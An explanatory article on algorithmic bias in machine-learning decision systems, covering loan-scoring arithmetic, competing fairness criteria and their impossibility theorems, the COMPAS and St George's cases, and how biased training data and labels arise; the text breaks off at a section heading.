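# Algorithmic bias in deployed machine-learning models and its place among safety harms

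## How a model comes to make decisions about people

A computer model shows algorithmic bias when its outputs systematically depart from a stated statistical, legal or moral standard, and this affects some groups of people more than others. The term is used mostly about machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from patterns in past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks, employers, hospitals, courts and public agencies use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a model's outputs or errors, whether or not it is justified. Researchers have found many disparities in systems now in use. People still disagree about whether a biased decision is also a safety failure, as an injury from a faulty machine is.

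### From old loans to a new decision

A hypothetical bank that makes small loans has kept records of 50,000 of them. Each record holds the customer's income, existing debts, time in the current job, late payments and postcode, as the bank knew them on the day the customer applied. These inputs are the model's features. Each record also shows whether the borrower later defaulted, which the bank defines as missing three payments in a row. This outcome is the label, which the model will learn to predict. It is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid.

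Somebody at the bank had to choose that label. The bank wants to know who is a good customer, but its files don't record that, so it uses three missed payments as a stand-in. If it had chosen "ever paid late" or "cost the bank money overall", the same records would have produced a different model. The lecture *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) describes this as translation: the people building the model must turn their problem into a question about the value of some "target variable", and the right choice is often not obvious.

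The simplest model for the purpose multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This number is the score, an estimate of the applicant's chance of default. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores are worthless. Training changes the weights a little at a time to make one chosen quantity, the objective, as small as possible. For a yes-or-no label, the objective is usually the log loss, which assigns a penalty of −ln(p) to each past borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) to each who repaid. The penalty for a borrower who defaulted is about 0.1 if the score was 0.9 and 2.3 if the score was 0.1. The computer averages the penalties over all 50,000 records and keeps adjusting the weights until the average stops falling. Larger models have millions of weights or more and a more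 complicated formula, but they are trained by the same steps.

The average does not depend on which group a borrower belongs to, so a model can perform well on it while treating some of the people it scores badly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a model that might maximise a lender's profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because the training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing to lend in particular neighbourhoods on racial grounds.

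A bank turns a model's score into a decision by setting a threshold, a cut-off that separates approval from refusal. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, simulates this choice for a bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If the bank is too lenient, it lends to many people who default, and if it is too strict, it turns away many who would have repaid. Provided the scores are accurate probabilities of default, a loan to someone whose chance of default is p earns 300(1 − p) − 700p dollars on average, which is positive only when p is below 0.30. A bank that cared only about being right as often as possible would set its threshold at 0.50, since anyone below that is more likely to repay than not. An applicant with a score of 0.34 will probably repay, but the profit-seeking bank refuses her because loans like hers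 lose $40 each on average. Her refusal follows from the managers' choice of threshold, which no improvement to the model's formula would make for them.

In the last step, a clerk sees the applicant's file on a screen with a score and the word "decline". The bank's rules determine whether the clerk may overrule the recommendation, how much she must write to justify doing so, and whether the applicant can ask for a second look. A clerk with forty files to clear by lunchtime will not overrule many. The deployed system consists of the model, the threshold, the staff and the procedures, so two banks that bought the same model could treat the same applicant quite differently.

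### Counting the errors

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a loan, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. A "positive" is a person the model flags as having the outcome it predicts. Here that outcome is default, so the bank refuses the loan when an applicant is flagged. The model can be right or wrong both about the people it flags and about those it doesn't, which gives four possible results.

| What the applicant would have done, and what the bank did | Group A | Group B |
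|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused (true positive) | 120 | 210 |
| Would default, approved (false negative) | 80 | 90 |
| Would repay, refused (false positive) | 80 | 140 |
| Would repay, approved (true negative) | 720 | 560 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome: 200 of 1,000 in group A, or 20%, and 30% in group B. The selection rate is the share that gets the favourable decision, in this case a loan, and it comes to 80% for A and 65% for B. The false positive rate takes only the people who would have repaid and asks how many of them the bank refused. For A the answer is 80 out of 800, or 10%, and for B it is 140 out of 700, or 20%. The false negative rate does the same for the people who would have defaulted, of whom the bank approved 40% in group A and 30% in group B. (Wattenberg and his co-authors treat the granted loan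 as the positive, which swaps the names and leaves the counts as they are.)

A reliable applicant from group B is therefore twice as likely to be refused a loan as one from group A. Yet the bank could point out that 60% of the people it refused in each group would have defaulted (120 of 200 in A and 210 of 350 in B), so its refusals are equally sound in both. Both statements are true, and which one matters depends on the standard of fairness. The higher base rate in B accounts for part of the gap in loans, but a gap can arise even when base rates are equal. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, the two groups are equally likely to repay, but their scores are spread differently, so a common threshold still gives one group fewer loans.

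A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns what the people it refused would have done. The industrial psychologist Robert Guion ran into the same difficulty with hiring tests in 1966, since an employer sees only how the people it hired turned out. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that Guion called it unfair discrimination when people with equal chances of success in a job have unequal chances of getting it, and recognised that nobody can observe a chance of success.

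A and B can be any two sets of people, but discrimination law covers protected groups, whose members share a characteristic that decision-makers may not discriminate on. The central US statute, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bars employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also bars bodies that receive federal money, such as universities, from discriminating by race, colour or national origin.

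### How a language model differs

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, without a column of defaults or other verdicts on people. According to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, one openly published collection, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens, about 85% of them from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A second phase, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains that developers first continue the next-token training on a smaller set of dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and then commonly tune the model on preferences. People or other AI models compare answers, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which ones they favour. The developers then adjust the language model until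 its answers score well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models describes a similar process. The first phase used web text, other datasets and text from other models, and post-training aimed at values the company has written down, with paid workers helping by selecting the answers they preferred. A recruiter can then ask such a model to rank job applicants, even though it may never have been trained on labelled examples of that task, and there is no record of its errors on the task until somebody tests it.

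### From a London medical school to a research field

The arithmetic of the loan table is older than machine learning. An exam is a simple model in which the questions are features, the marks add up to a score, and the pass mark is a threshold. After the Civil Rights Act brought employment and college tests under suspicion, American researchers worked from 1966 to 1976 on mathematical definitions of a biased test. Hutchinson and Mitchell show that several of these are identical to definitions computer scientists developed about forty years later. The earlier researchers also found that some of their definitions were incompatible with each other, and by the end of the 1970s the work had mostly ended without agreement on which to use.

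At about that time Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, was writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its applicants without an interview, and about 70% of those it interviewed received an offer, so the initial screening determined most outcomes. Franglen, who was one of the assessors, studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate them. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human panel, and their decisions matched 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

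The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse. A non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's medical school, saw an administrator using the program and asked them to change one candidate's details. Collier recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that the candidate scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a woman who was not white, which would have ruled out an interview. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to Britain's Commission for Racial Equality, which published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the school accepted that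 the allegations were proven (Hansard, *st georges medical school*, 1988).

In the editorial *A blot on the profession*, which the AI Incident Database now reproduces, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. They stressed that the program had only reproduced existing bias. Franglen wrote its rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in the present sense, but the logic was the same. The panel's past decisions served as the label and agreement with the panel as the test of success, so a program that discriminated as the panel did would score highly.

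In their editorial, Lowry and Macpherson noted that about 12% of the students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London school. They found this more worrying than reassuring because it raised the question of what other schools were doing. Selectors elsewhere may have discriminated as much or more, but there was no code that a commission could examine for evidence of it.

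The subject stayed small for a long time afterwards. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of techniques for reducing bias, includes only three to seven publications a year from 2009 to 2016. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, the score had marked 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. These are false positive rates, as in the loan table. Lenders and Oloo (2024) reviewed 1,570 papers in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* and found a notable rise in work on criminal risk scores in the years after ProPublica's analysis. Interest in hiring grew similarly after reports in 2018 that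 Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool that favoured men.

ProPublica's story often gets credit for the whole field, which is probably too much. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias and found that the yearly count grew gradually to 53 in 2021, then jumped to 145 in 2023 and 156 in 2025. The steepest growth coincided with the spread of language models. The main conference has also grown. FAT* had 17 peer-reviewed papers on its programme in 2018, its first year, while its successor, FAccT, accepted 325 of 985 submissions in 2026.

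Much of this literature treats an unfair decision as a harm done by a machine, which invites comparison with the harms that engineers have long worried about. Suppose that on the same afternoon a driverless car hits a cyclist and the invented bank refuses a loan to a woman in group B who would have repaid it. Both events trace back to training data, an objective and a threshold that somebody chose. The cyclist has a broken leg, and everyone at the roadside can see that something went wrong. The woman receives a letter, and neither she nor the clerk could tell from her file that the decision was a mistake, or that people like her get more than their share of such mistakes. The bank's managers may be satisfied, since the system is doing what they set it up to do. Are these the same kind of failure?

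## What counts as bias

The word "biased" has a statistical sense and an ordinary one. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average, like a bathroom scale that always reads a kilogram too heavy. In ordinary speech, a biased decision is an unfair one. The bank could therefore describe its lending system as working properly, while the reliable applicant it turned away could describe the same system as biased. People arguing about whether the refusal was a failure first have to separate the two senses.

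Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), call a system biased only if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others, so the term carries a moral judgment. In one of their examples, an automated credit adviser is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, because a surname is not a proper ground for refusing credit. Turning down people who consistently fail to pay their bills is not bias, because a lender has good reason to avoid them. Nor is a random glitch that affects a few good customers, because it is not systematic.

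Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, prefer an older and more neutral sense of bias as any deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, legal or moral, and the same thing can be biased by one and unbiased by another. They cite figures showing that women hold 7.8% of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% of those in speech and language pathology. Both professions are statistically biased because their make-up differs from the population's. Whether either is morally biased depends on how the differences arose and how jobs ought to be distributed, which the percentages don't show. Even a claim of statistical bias needs a named standard. A driverless car trained only in Pittsburgh may match that city's driving habits very well and still be biased relative to the whole United States, where its makers intend to use it.

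Sometimes a developer can meet one standard only by departing from another. A lender that leaves out a legally protected characteristic may lose information that helps to predict default, and so accept a statistical bias to avoid a legal one. Danks and London also describe a model for allocating healthcare whose designers deliberately train it on the distribution they want instead of the one that exists, because they think the present one is wrong. (Such corrections can overshoot, as they have in some image generators.)

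The neutral sense of bias, deviation from a standard, is more useful for measurement because people who disagree about justice can still agree on the size of a deviation. However, almost everything is biased by some standard. Algorithmic bias is narrower because the deviation must be systematic and must affect some groups more than others. Even so, a claim of algorithmic bias is weak until the person making it names the standard and defends it.

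### Treatment and impact

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, in which a rule that never mentions the group disproportionately disadvantages its members without adequate justification. The admissions program at St George's, which penalised applicants with non-European names, is an example of disparate treatment. If a bank rejects every loan applicant who has spent less than two years in their present job, and members of group B change jobs more often, the rule has a disparate impact on them. In employment cases, an employer can defend a rule with a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it.

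Disparate treatment concerns the process and disparate impact the outcome, and a developer who removes one may leave the other in place. Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not guarantee equal treatment, because other features can encode it. Equal outcomes do not guarantee it either. Ferrara points out that a model might favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, with the effects cancelling in the overall selection rates. To detect this, Ferrara proposes splitting each score into each feature's contribution, then training a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. This test is very strict, since a lending model that used only income would fail it wherever the groups' incomes differ, and many lawyers would call that a question of impact.

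### Three ways to compare groups

Researchers have expressed these ideas as formulas, in which Y is the true outcome (1 if the person would default), Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 if it flags the person), S is the score and G is the group. The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of people in group a whom the model flags.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of every group:

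P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity does not depend on who actually has the outcome being predicted. The four-fifths rule in American hiring is a looser version of it. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to jobs and university places, where law or policy may call for selecting equal proportions of each group, but hard to justify when a court is trying to predict who will reoffend.

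Equal error rates, which researchers also call equalised odds or error rate balance, require the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

The thought behind this is that two people who would both repay should run the same risk of a mistaken refusal, whatever their group.

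Calibration requires that, for every score s, people with that score have the outcome equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

A stricter version also requires this share to equal s, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.30 default. Predictive parity applies the same idea to the flag instead of the score. It compares the groups' positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In the loan table of the previous section, the PPV was 60% in both groups.

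An error rate measures how often the model flagged people who behaved the same way, while calibration concerns how often people with the same score had the outcome. Equal error rates and equal calibration across groups both sound like equal treatment, and for a while it seemed reasonable to want both.

### Why the standards collide

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. The model correctly flags a share of these people, the true positive rate (TPR), which makes TPR × pN true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones; with a PPV of 80%, for instance, one flag is wrong for every four that are right. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

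FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In another example, two groups of 1,000 people, C and D, have base rates of 50% and 20%. The model has a positive predictive value (PPV) and a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% in both groups.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
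| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The model identifies the same share of cases in each group, and the same share of its flags are correct. Even so, someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group C. The model flags more people in C, so it makes more mistakes there, and C has fewer people without the outcome.

The gap in false positive rates could be closed, but the two groups' PPVs would then differ. Wrongly flagging another 120 people in group D would raise its false positive rate to 20%, but half the flags in D would then be wrong and nobody in C would be better off. Cutting C's false positives from 100 to 25 would be much better, but it would raise C's PPV to 94%, and the model may not have the information it would need. The formula also explains most of the gap in the loan table. If the bank had caught only 60% of the defaulters in group B, as it did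 in group A, its false positive rate would still have been 17% in B, compared with 10% in A.

Chouldechova's theorem follows directly from the equation. If base rates differ, a model with equal PPVs cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The usual exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction, but the equation also allows a model that misses the same share of cases in each group, provided every flag is correct, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups.

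Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are strict calibration, equal average scores in both groups for people with the outcome, and equal average scores in both groups for people without it. Let p be a group's base rate, and let m₁ and m₀ be its average scores for people with and without the outcome. Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so p = (1 − p)m₀ + p·m₁, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = m₀/(1 − m₁). If m₀ and m₁ are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect and the right-hand side becomes 0/0. Equal base rates make all three conditions possible but don't guarantee them. One way to meet them is to give everyone the base rate as a score, but that doesn't distinguish between people.

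Kleinberg et al. show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the data come close to one of the two exceptions, so accepting near-equality does not help much. The theorem also applies to any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts.

Later work has made the conflict harder to avoid. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) replaces calibration with a weaker condition, base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. If the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3, average scores of 5/6 and 1/2 satisfy this condition, even though both are too high by 1/6 and so neither group's scores are calibrated. Base rate tracking is still incompatible with the two balance conditions, apart from the same exceptions. *Algorithmic fairness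 with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) shows that, under some assumptions about how risk is spread within each group, different outcome rates guarantee gaps in many of the common measures at once.

### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute over COMPAS began before most of these results appeared, and they explain why neither side could settle it with data. ProPublica called the tool biased because its false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the people the tool marked as high-risk reoffended at similar rates whether they were Black or white, which is predictive parity. Flores and colleagues also disputed ProPublica's analysis, arguing that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it.

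Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica had used and at higher ones. Its error rates differed between the two groups across the range of cut-offs, including the stricter one that some critics preferred. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With such different base rates, a tool with predictive parity would inevitably have unequal error rates.

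The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every high-risk defendant a longer penalty than every low-risk one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's gap of about 22 percentage points and an extra year in custody, that is about 80 days. The theorem shows that Northpointe could not have equalised everything, but under such a policy a Black defendant who would never have reoffended still faces a longer expected sentence than a white defendant who would never have reoffended.

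Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two sides were measuring different things. Predictive parity bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while the balance of errors bears on whether the treatment is fair. This seems to us to describe the dispute correctly, but it leaves open how much of one a judge should give up for the other.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, draws a more optimistic lesson from the theorems, which is that most of the competing criteria may not be requirements of fairness. A single perfectly fair procedure that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it.

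Hedden's procedure predicts coin tosses. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then enters room A or room B at random. The predictor reads the label, reports that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do as well, and the prediction doesn't depend on the room. Suppose the coins are distributed as follows and land heads at exactly the labelled rates.

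| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Landed heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

In Hedden's coin example, the two rooms have equal base rates of heads, but the predictions still violate demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity because Room B has more coins with labels near 0.5, which are harder to predict. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, the predictions satisfy only calibration, because a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room.

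The conclusion is limited, since Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness and that calibration alone is probably not enough to make a model fair. Hedden argues only briefly for calibration, on the grounds that without it the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. Calibration can also require using group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that those in room A landed heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%, the only calibrated forecast would be one that used the room. Applied to people, that would be disparate treatment, but Hedden would sooner give up blindness to group membership than calibration.

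*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects that the label describes one particular coin, which someone could have tossed a thousand times. Nobody can release a defendant a thousand times, so a tool like COMPAS has to estimate the risk from what other people did. The paper imagines a car insurer that can set a driver's premium with either of two models, one trained only on that driver's own record and the other on the records of many drivers, some of them similar. Under the second model, the driver pays for other people's behaviour. Viganò and colleagues think this is wrong unless something outweighs it, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Equal error rates might then help make the practice acceptable. Some philosophers deny that people have this claim, and the argument shows only that equal error rates could be a requirement for tools of this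 kind. Hedden has a second version of the case that is harder to answer in this way, in which the people scored by any calibrated model of reoffending or default are assigned to rooms at random. Their error rates may differ by room, but it is hard to believe that the model has wronged anyone because of the room they are in.

Other critics doubt the special place Hedden gives to calibration. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) imagines a tool that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a white woman aged 20, scores 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. It is unclear which of these figures is Emily's risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and calibration within one chosen grouping does not solve it. Only a perfect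 predictor is calibrated within every possible group, since for any other predictor, one could define a group made up of the people it got wrong. Hu allows that calibration might have another justification, and thinks that rival criteria face the same problem when their defenders use them to show fairness to individuals.

Hu also discusses an objection by the philosopher Benjamin Eva. In Eva's example, an insurer's model gives some older and younger drivers the same risk score of 5%, although the true risk is 2.5% for the older drivers and 3.75% for the younger. At another score the error is in the opposite direction, and the two errors offset each other. Eva concludes that the model is not unfair to older drivers overall, and proposes base rate tracking as a better criterion. Hu replies that this is little consolation to an older driver with good credit whose risk the model overstates.

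Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and doubts that algorithms are different. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe one case in which violating calibration is unfair and another in which it is not. On balance, Hedden's claim that a gap in error rates does not by itself prove a model is unfair looks strong, while the case for calibration as a fairness requirement is considerably weaker.

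### Two hard cases

Suppose the bank acquires a model that predicts every default correctly. The bank then refuses 200 people in group A and 300 in group B, all of whom would have defaulted. The model satisfies calibration and equal error rates but not demographic parity, which no perfect forecast can satisfy when base rates differ. Few people would call this model biased, although the disparity in refusals is real, which is a good reason to distinguish bias from disparity.

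In practice, even an accurate forecast is accurate only on average. The bank's current system is unbiased by the standard of predictive parity but biased by the standard of equal error rates. The definition of bias doesn't settle which standard to use, but how the bank uses the forecast may help decide. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that making a prediction and acting on it have different aims and raise separate questions of fairness. If the bank used its scores to offer free debt advice, a false positive would only mean an unnecessary phone call to the customer. But the bank uses them to refuse credit, so a false positive denies her the loan, and each group's false positive rate matters much more.

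Bias is harder to judge when the base rates themselves result from past discrimination. Suppose employers and lenders shut out members of group B for decades, leaving them with less savings and therefore more likely to default after losing a job. The 30% default rate is correct, and so is the model's forecast. The formulas above use only groups, scores, verdicts and outcomes, so they would give the same results if B's higher default rate had an innocent cause. Calling the refusals biased therefore requires a moral standard, for example that people should not bear the consequences of an injustice done to their own group.

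Hedden would attribute the unfairness to background social conditions, and would often look for the remedy there or in how people act on the forecast. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge that burdens poorer drivers most. A city could keep the charge simple and cut income tax for lower earners instead of adding exemptions. This is sensible advice for a government. A bank cannot change the tax system, and its applicants need the money now, but it can change its thresholds and loan terms.

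Others think the model itself should be more than accurate. In their healthcare example, Danks and London allow designers to train away from a bad status quo because the model will help shape the future population. The handout *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that predictions themselves should meet a standard of justice, but warns engineers against trying to build a just society by technical means. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that a model's statistical properties reveal much about what happens to people, and would examine the organisation that uses it.

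It seems reasonable to call the model in this case statistically unbiased and the deployed system biased by the moral standard just described. That doesn't settle whether the bank should lend more freely to group B. Doing so would give loans to more people who repay, but also to more people who default, and a default can leave a poor family worse off than a refusal. Better loan terms might help such families more than a lower approval threshold.

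All of this assumes the 30% figure is accurate. If the bank had pursued late payers in group B more aggressively and recorded more defaults there as a result, a model could match the bank's records perfectly and still overestimate that group's risk of default.

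## How bias enters through training data

A bank's loan records depend on who chose to apply, whom clerks approved, which late payers collectors pursued hardest, and what someone decided to write down. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, object that the phrase "biased data" hides this history. They distinguish seven sources of harm, three of which arise as the data are produced. Historical bias is already present in the world the data describe. Representation bias occurs when the data underrepresent part of the population, and measurement bias occurs when the recorded features or labels reflect the truth less accurately for some groups than for others. The other four arise later, as developers build, test and deploy a model.

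In an example from Suresh and Guttag, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her colleague has a model for hiring lab technicians that rarely rates women as suitable. He collects many more women's résumés, but nothing changes because the labels are people's ratings, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones. Suresh and Guttag describe the difference using a function s, which draws a sample of people from the population, and functions r and t, which turn their real characteristics and outcomes into recorded features and labels. Collecting more data of the same kind repeats s without changing r or t, so it can only fix problems in s.

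### Too few examples of a group

Suppose only 1,000 of the bank's 50,000 borrowers belong to group B. A short time in a job is a warning sign among the other borrowers but normal in group B, where many people do seasonal work. With so few examples, anything the model learns about group B is unreliable. A bigger file would help with that, but if group B still supplied only 2% of the records, training would still favour weights that suit the other borrowers, because it minimises the average penalty across all records. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) describes how training can then fit the boundary between positive and negative predictions mainly to the larger group, even in large samples. The boundary may cut through the smaller group's positives and lower its true positive rate. The bank needs more borrowers from group B in particular, or a model that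 can learn a separate rule for them.

ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images that many developers have used to train models, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite research in which a classifier trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in a picture from Pakistan or India.

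This fault is the easiest to detect, because comparing error rates by group on new data will usually reveal it, but the test needs enough people from the group. Ferrara warns that auditors of small groups often mistake noise for unfairness. If a group's true false positive rate is 10% and the test includes 20 members who would have repaid, the measured rate will be 20% or more about one time in eight.

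The usual remedy is to balance the training data, but recent results are mixed. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying one group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the data included none from that source. The researchers attribute this to how differently a model represents the groups internally. If a disease looks much the same in both groups, the model can learn about one from examples of the other. In two large radiology models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray added about three percentage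 points of accuracy. These groupings were coarse, though, and finding little effect for white and non-white patients does not rule out a larger one for a smaller ethnic group.

Balancing the training data also fails when a group's cases are harder for some other reason. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025), a study of software that detects voice disorders, tested training on equal numbers of healthy and disordered speakers from every group. It concludes that unequal proportions were not a significant cause of the poor results for younger and older speakers.

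### Records of past decisions

Past discrimination can affect even accurate records by changing people's lives, as in the earlier case of group B's higher default rate. Suresh and Guttag would call this historical bias. No accuracy test will reveal it, and collecting more records won't remove it, but designers can over- or under-sample to build a dataset without the same pattern.

Training labels can also be discriminatory when they record people's past decisions. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models this with a résumé-scoring system in which a biased process turns some of one group's true positives into negatives. If 30% of applicants from group B are suitable, but managers wrongly record 30% of those as unsuitable, the data will show a suitability rate of only 21%. That rate will be the same in a file of 1,000 applicants as in one of 100,000, so more data only makes the estimate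 of the wrong rate more precise. The test records contain the same biased labels, so the model will look accurate. Comparing selection rates would show a gap between the groups but not its cause.

The best-known example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous insiders. Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, which learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars, and by 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models had been trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges.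 Amazon neutralised these terms, but the insiders said the models might still find other ways to discriminate. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Dastin does not report what outcome Amazon's models were predicting, so the common claim that the tool learned from sexist recruiters goes further than the evidence. A model that scored applicants by their resemblance to a mostly male pool could have developed the same biases even if every recruiter had been fair. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people and produced nearly random results. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

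### Labels that measure groups differently

The label is often a recorded event that stands in for the real one, such as an arrest instead of a crime or a diagnosis instead of an illness. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that counts workers' mistakes at several factories but monitors one more closely, which makes that factory's workers appear worse. Similarly, if two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 offenders, and the police arrest 30% of the offenders in the first group and 60% in the second, the records will show 60 offenders in the first and 120 in the second. A model calibrated to these records will give the second group twice the risk. It will also pass a calibration test, because the test uses arrests too.

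Detecting the error requires a second, independent measurement. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and on low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. National survey figures may not fit Oakland exactly, and some people lie about drug use in surveys, though they have more reason to hide it from the police than from health researchers. Neither problem seems likely to explain a 200-fold difference.

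In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had a higher recorded reoffending rate than white defendants. Suresh and Guttag point out that such data use rearrest to measure reoffending, and that the police watch minority communities more closely. The gap may therefore reflect differences in both behaviour and policing, and the records alone cannot show how much each contributes.

A flawed label can also mislead the people checking for bias. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examined models that outline structures in medical images. It found that judging a model against flawed outlines misrepresented the real gap in its performance between age groups, which it calls the "Biased Ruler" effect. Training on the flawed outlines made the bias worse, even with equal numbers of younger and older patients. Better measurement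 helps here, even if it has to cover fewer people.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

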